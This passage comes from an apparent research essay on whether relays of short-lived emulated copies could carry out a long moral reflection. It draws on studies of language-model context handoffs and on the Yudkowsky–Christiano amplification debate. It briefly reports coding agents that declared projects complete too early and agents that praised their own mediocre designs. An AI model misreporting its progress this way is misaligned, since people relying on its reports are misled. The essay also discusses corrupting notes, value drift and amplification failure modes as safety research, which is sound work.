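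The model never wrote a separate summary, but the researchers rewarded it only when its final answer was correct, which encouraged it to put whatever the next chunk would need near the end of each chunk. They trained a small model this way on about 40,000 competition problems. For comparison, they trained the same model to reason for 24,000 tokens in one context.

The relay did slightly better on three sets of competition problems, and at least as well on science and programming questions. A version limited to one 8,000-token context did 5.5% worse, so the later chunks helped. When the researchers allowed more reasoning than in training, the unbroken version soon stopped improving, but the relay solved some problems only after about 140,000 tokens. That is 34 chunks, which is a lot for these experiments but far fewer than 521,800 weekly episodes.

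More surprisingly, the relay worked fairly well without any special training. The original model recovered most of its usual performance, and so did much larger ones. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from written human reasoning, which may already carry forward the results that later steps need. If so, this is encouraging for copies of a person.

The larger models did about as well as usual on seven-by-seven crosswords, but fell behind on fourteen-by-fourteen ones, where words they had already found could drop out of the last 4,000 tokens. Some moral reasoning is like a proof, in which each step needs only a few earlier results. But trying to hold consistent views about promises, punishment and animals is more like solving a large crossword, because changing one answer can spoil several others.

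### A million tiny steps

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that researchers tested in 2025 could rarely write out a full solution for more than five or six disks.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, for every move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The software discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.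 One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system got every move right.

This is about twice as many handoffs as a ten-thousand-year relay of weekly episodes would need. So a very long task can still be completed when it is split into very short pieces, at least if a short note can describe the current state completely and the system can catch errors at each step. The positions of the disks are a complete description, like the running tally of coin flips, because it doesn't matter how they got there.

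The researchers also supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and they tested only execution, though they report promising early results on multiplication with a version that also votes on how to split the problem. A long reflection would include some execution. For example, copies might check each of fifty principles against a thousand cases to see which ones it covers, which would make 50,000 small tasks. But most of the difficulty is in finding the principles.

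### Trees that read long documents

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system structured more like a tree. The system stores a long document outside the context. The top-level model receives only basic information about the document, such as its length and a short extract, and writes code that splits the document into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the answers. Pointers in strong HCH would let a copy handle a long book in much the same way.

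One test required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a document that easily fit into the context. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own. An agent that summarized the document as it read did no better. The tree scored 58 with one level of calls below the top and 76 with three.

The tree mattered less when the model had to find a few relevant documents among a thousand. It answered 91% of those questions correctly, compared with about 71% for the summarizing agent, though that agent used a weaker model to write its summaries. An ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file and searched them got 94%. Keeping the original text available seems to be enough for this kind of task.

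Extra levels can also worsen performance. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, adding a second level lowered the score on one test from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to programming mistakes in the lower calls, which spoiled the work of the calls above them.

Their most relevant result for a long reflection comes from reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. The tree raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, mainly through large gains in logic and chess. But its math score fell from 26% to 5.6%, and rose to 32% only when the researchers added hints about how to break the problems up. A tree is much less useful to someone who doesn't yet know how to divide the question, and in moral philosophy nobody can supply the hints.

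### Coding agents that start afresh

Anthropic's 2025 guide covers software projects that take hours or days. According to ZenML's summary of the same work, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), agents that lost their memory between sessions duplicated work, left features unfinished or declared the project complete too early. Anthropic had the first agent set up a list of features, a progress file and a history of changes to the code. Each later agent made a little progress and left the code in a clean state for the next one. Ought's programmers had learned similar lessons about ten-minute turns.

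Anthropic later explained that restarting had helped because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work prematurely as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Summarizing the earlier history and letting the same agent continue did not fully solve this, but starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff did. The next model the engineer used, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly lacked the tendency, so the engineer removed the restarts and ran each project as one continuous session with automatic summaries. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the restarts were no longer useful by then.

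These are an engineer's observations, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that restarts are worth doing only while they fix a weakness in the worker. Anthropic eventually replaced the worker, which loosely resembles editing a person to endure a long reflection. That is harmless if the goal is only a working program, but it would matter much more in a reflection on values, where changing the thinker might also change the verdict.

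Fresh contexts still have some uses with newer models. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did 2.8% better on a difficult web-search test when it could give subtasks to agents with fresh contexts.

### How much a summary loses

Later studies measured the loss more carefully. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted the agent partway through. Another model summarized the history in about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary. It then succeeded only 56.7% of the time on average across twelve summarizing models, and 68.5% with the best one. Some of these failures may have occurred because the agent could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed.

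When the interruption came three quarters of the way through a task instead of one quarter, success fell from 53% to 35% in web search but rose from 64% to 86% in programming. Chen and colleagues explain that a programmer's progress is saved in the files, while most of what a searcher has found exists only in the history. A copy thinking about ethics would be more like the searcher, unless it regularly turned its thoughts into finished essays and worked examples.

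Files don't record everything, though. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents at 181 points and gave their successors the files alone, the files with notes, or the files with a full log. Notes reduced the typical number of steps by 20 to 46%, but raised the share of tasks solved by only 1 to 10 percentage points. Successors with only the files needed the most steps when the previous agent had just responded to a failed test, because the files didn't show what had failed or why the code had changed.

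Liu (2026) made the most direct comparison between a relay and one continuous thinker in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. The experiment used 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One is a machine with two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which show how to set the dials. An agent plays one "life" at a time and scores from zero to five. In the continuous version, one agent plays eight lives and keeps its whole history. In the relay, eight fresh agents play one life each and pass on a note of up to 300 characters.

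That is enough space for all the rules. When given a note written by the designer, each of the six models scored at least 4.6. But all six did worse in the relay than in the continuous version, and for most of them, eight agents in a relay got about as far as one agent did in four lives. The relays progressed slowly, but on average they were still improving at the end.

Liu then changed one part of the handoff at a time. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its relay lost the most.

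| Arrangement | Average score in the last four lives |
|---|---|
| Relay, with each note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Relay, with each note based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| Relay, with each new agent reading the full record and no notes | 4.29 |
| One agent that keeps its whole history | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no loss, and the 300-character limit caused some, but most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Liu suggests that when a rule takes several lives to work out, it exists at first only as scattered observations. The writer leaves them out because they don't seem important, so later agents can't combine them with their own.

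Asking the writers to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open made little difference. Giving them 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Repeatedly condensing notes to keep them short could therefore lose useful observations. It would be safer to keep every copy's original papers and have later copies summarize those.

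Relays lost almost nothing in worlds that the single agent could solve within two lives. This may help explain why the human chains playing video games kept up with solo players. Liu's worlds also changed their layout after every life, so an agent could not just pass on a route. A reflection on values would presumably contain many harder questions, where no single episode provides enough evidence to see the pattern.

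### Where copies of a person would differ

All these experiments had a way to score the result. The math problems had known answers, and software could check the disks and run the programs. Moral reflection has no answer key, so nobody could measure how much a relay was losing or train copies to lose less.

Anthropic's engineer ran into a milder version of this problem with visual design. Agents confidently praised their own designs even when they were plainly mediocre. Using a separate agent as a critic helped, with written criteria and scored examples that matched the engineer's own preferences. A relay could also use some copies as critics, but nobody outside it would know the right answers well enough to correct them. Telling the agents in the criteria that the best designs were "museum quality" also pushed their work toward one particular look. The wording of a briefing that half a million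 copies read might have a similar effect on their ethics.

Language models also read much faster than people do. In Liu's experiment, letting each writer see the full record improved the notes most, but a human copy would soon be unable to read it all. If each copy produced 20,000 words of working papers in a week, after one year reading the full record would take a copy's whole 70-hour week.

Developers can train a model specifically for handoffs. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model's summaries when the whole task succeeds, and agents trained this way became better at programming tasks. Such training is hard even with an answer key because, as *RECAP* (2026) points out, the final result reveals little about the effect of any one summary. A person could practice writing notes before the operator saved the snapshot, but not over many thousands of scored attempts.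 Putting an emulation through that much training would change the person, possibly more than a mild endurance edit would. The models that did well in chunks without this training suggest that so much practice may not be necessary, at least for math.

The finding that a new agent can replace the old one without loss probably applies least well to people. In Liu's worlds, everything that happened to an agent was already text, so its successor could read all of it. A person who has thought about ethics for a week has also changed in ways that even a complete set of their notes would leave out.

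## Understanding that takes longer than one episode

Some ideas take so long to learn that a copy's episode would end before it had learned them. Better notes don't necessarily solve this, because each new copy has to start learning from the beginning. If an idea takes 300 hours to grasp and an episode lasts 70 hours, half a million episodes could produce a library of notes about the idea without anyone understanding it.

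Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued in writing about whether many short-lived thinkers could still use such an idea. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) criticizes Christiano's plan to build capable AI out of many short-lived imitations of people, and includes Christiano's replies throughout.

### Inventing something nobody can learn in a day

Yudkowsky imagines copies of a clever agent that each run for at most one day. Each copy starts the day knowing little mathematics beyond arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of these copies could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks. The method takes account of how the slope of the error changes without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million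 adjustable numbers.

He chose this example because it has no simple everyday equivalent. People can partly understand second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for an engineer to use the method. Even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The agents could succeed if each carried out one step of an intelligent computer program. Yudkowsky rules this out, because the agents would be like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine", a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. The inventions would come from the program, and someone would first have to make sure it was safe.

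### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

When Yudkowsky asked what such a system would look like, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody having any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and people outside think he is fluent in Chinese. Searle used it to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding.

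Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man does not. He worries instead that the man cannot use the room to order the food he likes. The room might hold a long conversation about restaurants, but the man's tastes would not affect it.

His kindness would have no effect either. Designers would choose someone for a long reflection because they trusted that person's judgment, but people can only judge what they understand. Suppose the verdict depends on a mathematical theory about future populations that takes three months to learn, and each copy lives for a day and checks one line. The theory might imply something dreadful about people in chronic pain, and every copy would reject the theory if they saw this, but they might only ever see the implication as a line of symbols. Yudkowsky adds that letting people depart from the rules wouldn't help much, because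 they wouldn't know when to.

One commenter on the exchange, Eli, suggested that ordinary companies are a partial counterexample. A company can do things that no employee could do alone, and Eli thought companies were only moderately misaligned because their executives understand fairly well what the whole company is doing. A tree of copies might work the same way if the copies near the top could understand, at least in outline, what everyone below was doing, but one day gives them very little time to do that.

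### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano agreed that people with good values could together carry out a process with bad values, and said his argument did not assume that a system made of good parts must be good. In his view, systems go wrong because something inside them is optimizing for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with agents that weren't doing this and combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing the problem. He also agreed that his method could do no better than letting one person think for as long as they liked, but he expected that even people who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

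Christiano thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can divide up intellectual work, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. In the comments, he said there was a good chance people could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without becoming "human transistors", and that good demonstrations might come within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later whether they had, he said they had not, and that progress was much slower than he had hoped, even on easier problems. Testing language models that already know calculus would not settle the question, because every copy would start with the understanding that the test is supposed to withhold.

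Christiano's boldest guess was that a ten-level tree of one-day copies could get from no calculus to general relativity. In history this took about 250 years, from Newton to Einstein, so the tree's three million person-years would be plenty if they weren't split into single days. The reader who had asked for the estimate, cousin_it, objected that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for a copy at each level. His comment became the highest-rated in the discussion, but nobody answered it.

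The days near the bottom are fairly easy to imagine, because someone who knows only algebra can do a surprising amount of calculus. To find the slope of x², they could expand (x + h)² − x² to get 2xh + h², divide by h to get 2x + h, and then let h shrink to zero, which leaves 2x. With a table of such results, they could find the slopes of more complicated formulas without remembering why the rules work. Christiano similarly claims in the comments that people can distribute anything they can formalize, because intuition mostly helps them reach the same conclusions faster than formal steps would.

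The days near the top are harder to describe. Some copy has to suggest that gravity might be the curvature of space and time, and decide that this is worth a hundred million copies' work. Formal rules can show that a calculation is correct, but not whether it is worth doing. Christiano answers that copies could replace a flash of insight with a search through many ideas, as long as they could evaluate each one reliably. But he accepts that a powerful search might find an idea that merely fools the evaluators.

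*Capability amplification* (2019, first published in 2016) asks how copies who live for one day and have never encountered calculus could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no copy could come to understand the subject from a day's reading. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would somehow have to write individual sentences that explained the theory correctly. The paper concludes that this "sounds like a hard problem."

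### Days, weeks and months

Much of this disagreement depends on the length of an episode. Christiano asked a skeptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. Together they would do about 1,900 years of work. The commenter thought they probably could, because someone with a week might spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists had found and still have time to add something. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week.

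Another commenter was less confident that week-long episodes would work. He could easily imagine a scientist spending the whole week absorbing earlier work and then disappearing before making any progress.

The one-day limit came from machine learning. Christiano wanted to train AI systems to imitate people, and Yudkowsky understood him to say that nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. Emulations don't need training examples, so a copy could work for as long as it stayed well. Yudkowsky also thought the problem would be less severe for "a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos", which he believed could do nice things.

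As a rough illustration, suppose a good student needs 2,000 hours to get from algebra to general relativity. Copies could spend years perfecting a course for a single student whose confusions they know firsthand, and might cut this to 500 hours, or 50 days at ten hours a day. A copy with only a week couldn't finish the course, but one with three months would have about 40 days left for new work.

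These numbers are guesses, and once the subject outgrew a three-month course, later copies would have to start from a saved expert.

### The universality hypothesis

Christiano's optimism depends on there being a threshold, as he hopes, above which people can eventually work out almost anything. Computers have a similar threshold. A machine that can do a few basic operations and has enough memory can run any program another computer can, though perhaps more slowly. If people are universal in a similar sense, short episodes delay their understanding of difficult ideas without permanently preventing it. If not, there may be "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand."

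In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define this property by comparing a question-answering system, such as a tree of copies, with another computation, such as a chess program. The question-answering system's beliefs are the answers it gives. The chess program can't answer questions, so an observer has to infer its beliefs from its moves. For example, it may play as if a pawn were worth three extra moves.

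A dominates C if an observer who knew about both sets of beliefs would always rely on A's. For any quantity X, this means that

E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

E is what the observer expects, E_A is what A expects, and Φ is what the observer has learned about the beliefs of A and C. If A gives White a 70% chance of winning and C gives White a 40% chance, the observer's estimate should be 70%. A is universal if it dominates every possible C, provided that A gets more resources when C is more complex. Christiano mainly wants A to need only slightly more resources than C.

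This standard is demanding. If C is a program that predicts something well for reasons nobody understands, the tree has to work out what facts its predictions depend on and what follows from those facts.

For a long reflection, the obvious choice for C is one person thinking for ten thousand years. If a tree of copies dominated that person, anyone who saw both verdicts would have reason to rely on the tree's, even though nobody in the tree had thought for long. But the definition is about beliefs that can be accurate or inaccurate, and philosophers disagree about whether moral verdicts can be. Christiano calls the definition preliminary, and he has not shown that any tree of people satisfies it.

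He favors limiting how much people are given to read, because arbitrarily complicated inputs could make them behave badly. But he also points out that a limit would remove "knowledge and know-how that can only be accessed on large inputs." For example, someone might be an excellent judge of whether a novel's narrator is lying, but only after reading three hundred pages.

*Capability amplification* contains an artificial version of this problem. Suppose a person's brain stores a yes-or-no answer for every string of ones and zeros, and the only way to get an answer is to read the string to them, one digit per second. If an episode lasts N seconds, no arrangement of copies can find the answer for a string of N + 1 digits. Christiano says this doesn't matter if the answers are random, but could matter a lot if they contain information about how to act effectively.

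The answers might also contain information about the person's values that could take more than a day to discover. Christiano thinks this would not be a catastrophe, because an AI with only a basic grasp of human values could still avoid terrible outcomes, stay under human control and keep up with its competitors, and it could learn the rest later. This reply seems good for an AI assistant, but it helps a long reflection much less, because people are supposed to learn the rest during the reflection.

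### Knowing more than anyone can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that much ordinary knowledge is hard to put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can recognize a face among thousands without being able to explain how. Cyclists stay upright by steering along curves whose radius, for a given angle of imbalance, depends on the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

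In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that tacit understanding also mattered in physics. He studied laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that other scientists had already described in print. None of them succeeded using written sources alone. The successful teams had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, and talking to a go-between who had never built one was not enough. Some of the people with working lasers didn't know which details were important. For instance, a builder could get the length of certain wires right without realizing that it mattered.

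The finding about go-betweens counts against a relay in which each copy meets only its predecessor. If one copy can't fully put an insight into words, the insight will reach later copies only if every copy in between acquires it rather than just hearing about it.

Copies would have some advantages over Collins's physicists. Every copy has the tacit knowledge the person had when the operator saved the starting snapshot, so only what copies learn during their episodes can be lost. This is a reason to choose someone who has already had experiences that take decades, such as raising children or watching their parents grow old. Copies also share habits they are not aware of, so a copy that built a laser from its predecessor's notes might cut the wires to the right length even if the notes don't mention it.

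A physicist whose laser doesn't work knows that something is missing, but a copy that reads about a moral insight and fails to grasp it may just find it obvious. "Everyone's suffering matters" sounds like a platitude both to someone who has known it for years and to someone who has never taken it seriously.

### Learning what different lives are like

Philosophers had already asked how much one person could learn about very different ways of living. According to full-information theories of well-being, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they fully understood all the lives they might lead. Like indirect normativity, these theories rely on the judgment of an improved version of someone. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that full-information theories are unworkable.

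*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate by the writer Gwern, divides Sobel's argument into cases. An adviser who has only heard about a life may lack information that only experience can provide. An adviser who lives all the lives has to do so in one of two ways.

In the serial model, the adviser lives each life in turn and remembers them all, but earlier lives change how later ones feel. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of first kisses. Someone who has already experienced many of them can't experience another as they would have if they had never been kissed.

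In the amnesia model, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, so that each first kiss still feels new, and gets all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life after living hundreds of others may be very different from living it, and the adviser may no longer be able to judge it properly. Sobel also suggested that the process might drive the adviser insane.

Sobel's critique counts against both continuous reflection and a relay of fresh copies, though Sobel was not writing about emulations. Continuous reflection is very much like the serial model and has the same problem. A person who has spent two hundred years believing that loyalty is overrated can't approach loyalty as a newcomer. A relay is like the amnesia model without the final step of restoring the memories. Each copy comes to its question fresh, but later copies have only reports of what earlier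 ones experienced.

His ice cream example from the 2009 paper helps explain the choice between them. To find out which flavor someone likes best, a careful tester would clean the person's palate between flavors, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. Fresh copies would be ideal for this because every copy has exactly the same palate. But no copy would taste more than a few flavors, and someone would have to choose the winner from written descriptions. In continuous reflection, one person would taste every flavor and could compare them, but only from memory and with a palate changed by thousands of earlier flavors.

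The critique is less damaging if the adviser doesn't have to be perfect. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument seems to assume the adviser must never make a mistake, which is more than anyone expects from other ways of making moral decisions. A commenter on Gwern's outline adds that a good theory could leave some pairs of lives unranked. Sobel wrote in 2009 that he still found informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, despite several serious criticisms. A long reflection has to meet an even lower standard than a theory of well-being, because it is worth having if it gives better answers than people would reach without it.

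In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky questions whether people who have lived a life are always the best judges of it. He says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. So a copy that has only read about an experience may sometimes judge it better than the copy that had it.

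Another of Sobel's objections supports short episodes. An adviser used to a nearly perfect existence might see an ordinary life as we would see our own lives after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. A continuous thinker in year eight thousand could easily come to think this way, particularly if their virtual life was a good one. A fresh copy is less likely to, because as far as it can remember, it was living an ordinary life yesterday.

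### Advisers who have become someone else

The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related criticism in 1995, which has two parts according to a review by Norlin (1995). The first is that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and a fully informed adviser might care about different things. For example, to understand how a blunt person's remarks hurt their friends, the adviser needs to empathize with those friends. But if the blunt person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move that person at all.

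Second, it may not make sense to imagine one adviser who fully appreciates very different lives. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves a person's tastes the same, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity is also choosing what sort of person to become. To appreciate either life fully, they would normally have to be that sort of person already. An adviser who could adapt enough to appreciate both might have no personality left with which to prefer one.

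This problem seems more serious for continuous reflection than for a relay. After thousands of years of trying to see the world through other people's eyes, a single thinker could become very wise or become Rosati's chameleon. Endurance edits would not prevent the second outcome and might make it more likely. In a relay, every copy has a definite character and starts out caring about what the original person cared about. But no copy will ever appreciate a way of life that takes this person more than one episode to appreciate.

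Norlin notes that Rosati never shows such an adviser to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficult problems. Rosati's objections also apply only to an adviser who must know everything about the options, not to one who needs to know only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Continuous reflection could aim for this lower standard.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends full-information theories by counting a person's ideals among their motives. On this view, someone who has always wanted to be more patient has some reason to listen to a more patient version of themselves, even if the two disagree. This supports continuous reflection if the thinker changes in ways the original person hoped for, but not if the changes come from exhaustion or from edits the person would have hated.

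Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a fully informed version of me can't reasonably want me to want something if I have no rational way of coming to want it. Its recommendations are therefore limited by what it can reliably convey to me. A copy's discoveries can likewise guide its successor only as far as the notes convey them.

### Ten weeks of imagined caregiving

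Suppose a copy has three months to think about what adults owe their aging parents. At first, it sees the duty as a debt. Parents spend eighteen years looking after their children, so the children owe them something comparable, and paying for a good nursing home would be enough.

The copy then spends ten weeks imagining, in as much detail as it can, that it is looking after a father with dementia. It reads caregivers' diaries and writes its own entry for every day. In week two, it imagines shouting at him for refusing to shower. In week five, it realizes that he refuses because he is afraid of the water. By the end, the copy no longer thinks of the duty as a debt, because nothing it could do would settle it. The father most needs somebody who knows him well enough to notice that he is frightened.

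After the exercise, which took about 700 hours, the copy writes two pages about this for its successor, who reads them in four minutes. The pages contain the new view, the argument against the old one, and the story about the shower.

The successor can follow the argument and may well accept it, but it will probably do worse than the first copy with new cases. For example, it might conclude that a daughter who hires a nurse has failed in her duty, since she has paid someone else to do the noticing. The first copy would disagree, because in week eight it imagined being so tired that it stopped noticing anything.

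The operator could measure some of this loss. The first copy would answer twenty test cases before and after the exercise, and hide both sets of answers from its successor. Suppose its answers change in nine cases. A fresh copy without the notes would give the original answers, so any change in the successor's answers would come from the notes. If the successor gives the new answer in five of the nine cases, the two pages of notes conveyed a little over half of the change. If that isn't enough, the first copy could write up more cases, or explain how to repeat the most useful parts of the exercise in a week.

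But the test cannot show whether the change was an improvement. After spending ten weeks with one imaginary father, the copy may have become attached to him and lost sight of everyone else. If so, it is good that the successor read only two pages. To find out, other fresh copies could spend ten weeks imagining the situation from different sides, perhaps as the father, or as a grandchild whose mother is never home. If they all moved away from the idea of a debt, the first copy probably learned something real. If each sided with the person it had imagined being, the exercise mostly produced sympathy.

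Even if every insight were real, no copy could have many of them at once. Suppose the reflection produces one such insight a year, and each takes ten weeks to acquire properly. After ten thousand years, acquiring them all would take about 1,900 years, and a copy with three months would have time for one. A continuous thinker would have acquired them all along the way, though by the end they might remember little of the first, from thousands of years earlier.

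## Value drift, copying errors and persuasive notes

Starting every episode from the same snapshot discards most of what the last copy learned, along with any problems it developed. A copy might end its week bitter, obsessed with one idea, or overconfident, but the next copy starts without these problems. This is the main safety argument for short episodes. Designers choose a person whose judgment they have some reason to trust, and in a relay the thinker is never more than one episode away from that person.

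In theory, a continuous thinker that lost one ten-millionth of its remaining original values every hour would have less than 0.02% of them left after ten thousand years. At the same rate, each copy in a relay of week-long episodes would lose at most about 0.002%.

### Solving problems and changing values

Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of "more thinking": solving specific problems and changing one's own values. He thinks it would be fairly safe to have ten copies of himself spend a subjective week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample. But he says that doing whatever a copy of him would have done after thinking about morality for ten thousand years "seems to positively beg for value drift." For cases in between, he suggests using common sense about how long the thinking lasts, what the problem is, and how much information comes out at the end.

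A relay keeps each stretch of thinking as short as in the theorem case, but the subject is still morality and the output is still large. Someone can check a proof line by line without their values changing, but checking a book of notes on ethics means taking its arguments seriously, and those arguments may change the reader's values before the reader has decided whether they should.

In reply, Wei Dai asked why anyone needs to solve this in advance, since the person could spend the first few years working out how to guard against drift afterwards. Armstrong answered that he had already found problems in such schemes that other people did not expect, and that people who told him their plans for long simulations had often not considered value drift. Someone who entered the simulation unaware of the problem might never get around to solving it. A relay has a modest advantage because its briefing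 can include a warning about drift, which every copy reads when it starts.

Wei Dai also argued that real life will soon be alien enough to change people's values too, so a well-designed virtual environment might be a safer place to think. This seems right, and it is easy to overlook if we assume that values would stay fixed without a long reflection. The argument also favors snapshots, because a snapshot saved today is out of reach of any persuasive technology invented in the next ten years, although it will also miss whatever people learn in that time.

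He was more worried about isolation than about drift, since he expected a person thinking alone for even a few years to go crazy. Another commenter proposed simulating a pleasant town of at least thirty people, ideally a few hundred, including the researchers' friends and families. Designers could combine this with short episodes by saving the whole town and restarting it each time. That would undo feuds and intellectual fashions as well as individual drift, but it would take perhaps a few hundred times as much computing as simulating one person.

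### What a reset leaves in place

The operator can restore the person but not the notes, because resetting the notes would erase the reflection's progress. So values can still drift over a relay, even though no individual's values drift very far.

How far the conclusions drift depends on how much the copies defer to the notes. In a simple model made for this report, each copy ends its week with a weighted average of the notes and the original person's view, plus a bias of one unit that is always in the same direction. If copies give the notes 90% of the weight, the relay settles ten units from the original view, where the pull back toward that view cancels the weekly bias. If they give the notes 99%, it settles a hundred units away. If they accept the notes completely, nothing pulls them back, and after ten thousand years the notes are 521,800 units away, even though every copy started with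 the original values.

Copies have good reasons to defer to earlier copies. They don't have time to check most of what they read, and they trust its author more than anyone else. A copy who dislikes a conclusion has only a few days of its own thinking to weigh against several centuries of work by people exactly as sensible as itself, and most sensible people in that position would assume they had missed something.

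### Whether one page can corrupt a reader

In an online exchange about AI systems built from many short runs of one person, a participant sketched an inductive argument that such a system could be safe. Almost no ordinary page of text corrupts a reader's values within an hour, so a copy who spends an hour reading one should still be trustworthy when it writes its own page. The next copy to read that page should then be fine too, and so on. The participant offered this only as an outline, and said they would want a much better answer than "I guess it's fine" before anyone ran the system.

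A skeptic objected that writing a corrupting page might not take superhuman intelligence, because someone with a model of the reader could find one by fairly crude trial and error. This matters most when outsiders can send messages in. The skeptic added that a copy could also have a mistaken philosophical epiphany and pass it on in good faith. Rerunning the episode with small random changes and averaging the results would remove a mistake caused by bad luck, but not one caused by this particular person's tendency to fall for a certain kind of argument or encouraged by the strange surroundings.

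The skeptic also noted that the system's own output is not ordinary text, so the induction no longer applies once that output becomes input. In a relay, this objection applies from the first handoff. Only the first copy works entirely from material that ordinary people wrote under ordinary conditions, and by year three thousand most of what a copy reads about ethics will be unlike anything a human society has tested on itself.

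"Almost no pages" is also a weak guarantee over ten thousand years. If each copy adds one page to the notes, and one page in a million would corrupt its readers, the chance of at least one such page is about 41%. Every later copy might then read it.

The skeptic doubted that anyone could argue rigorously for the safety of such a system without a deep understanding of how philosophical reasoning works and when it fails, but did not completely rule it out. Nobody has that understanding now. A long reflection could reasonably spend its first few centuries gaining it, but the copies would have to do that work before they had the protection.

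### An answer that repeats itself

Christiano considered an extreme case he called a virus, an answer V that leads anyone who reads it to answer V as well, whatever question they were working on. An oracle that always gives V satisfies his condition for considered judgment, J = R[J], because a person who consults it will also answer V.

He thought this unlikely, because a person can answer some questions without consulting anyone and would hardly answer those with a complicated virus. It also isn't clear that any text could affect people this way. He worried more about searches through huge numbers of possible answers and about questions that depend on each other in a circle, since either might turn up something with surprising effects. A harmful idea could spread without copying itself perfectly.

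A relay with a counter is safer in one way than an equation that defines the result. V can solve the equation without anyone having thought of it, but in a relay some copy has to write V before another can read it.

A milder virus seems much more likely. Suppose a copy writes, "We wasted two centuries on promises to the dead. Please don't reopen this, and keep this warning at the top." A considerate successor will obey and pass the warning on. The warning may be good advice, but copies would pass on bad advice just as reliably, because nobody who follows it will find out whether it is right.

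Limited space is enough to favor such notes, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the notes fill 420 pages and each week a fresh copy cuts one at random, so an ordinary page has a one in 420 chance of being cut. If a page containing an argument for its own importance is half as likely to be cut, it is about five hundred times as likely as an ordinary page to survive a century. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* lists this kind of selection as one way a group can go wrong even when every member is honest and cooperative.

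He gives another way that applies particularly to trees. One copy answers the question "What does the user want?", and another uses the answer to work out the best behavior. The second copy is then pursuing a description of someone's values, including its mistakes and omissions, even though both requests sound harmless. As in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy, good intentions at each step don't ensure a good result. Christiano thinks the people involved would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause this problem, not just be sensible.

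Another writer on HCH compared the danger to an attractor, a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance. On this view, a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed people into reproducing it would spread poorly, because one copying error would break it. A flattering idea would last longer. If copies passed on the claim that people like them are unusually good judges of ethics and one garbled it, the next would probably correct it.

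### Losing a point, and voting to keep it

Notes can also go wrong without persuading anyone. The errors that matter happen when a copy of the person reads one version of the notes and writes the next. Storing the files accurately is easy, because a computer can keep several copies of every bit and correct any that disagree. It can check the starting snapshot the same way before each episode.

The following calculation is also homemade. Suppose each handoff has a one in 100,000 chance of losing some key point, such as the reason for rejecting a tempting argument, and nobody ever recovers it. The chance that it survives all 521,800 handoffs is

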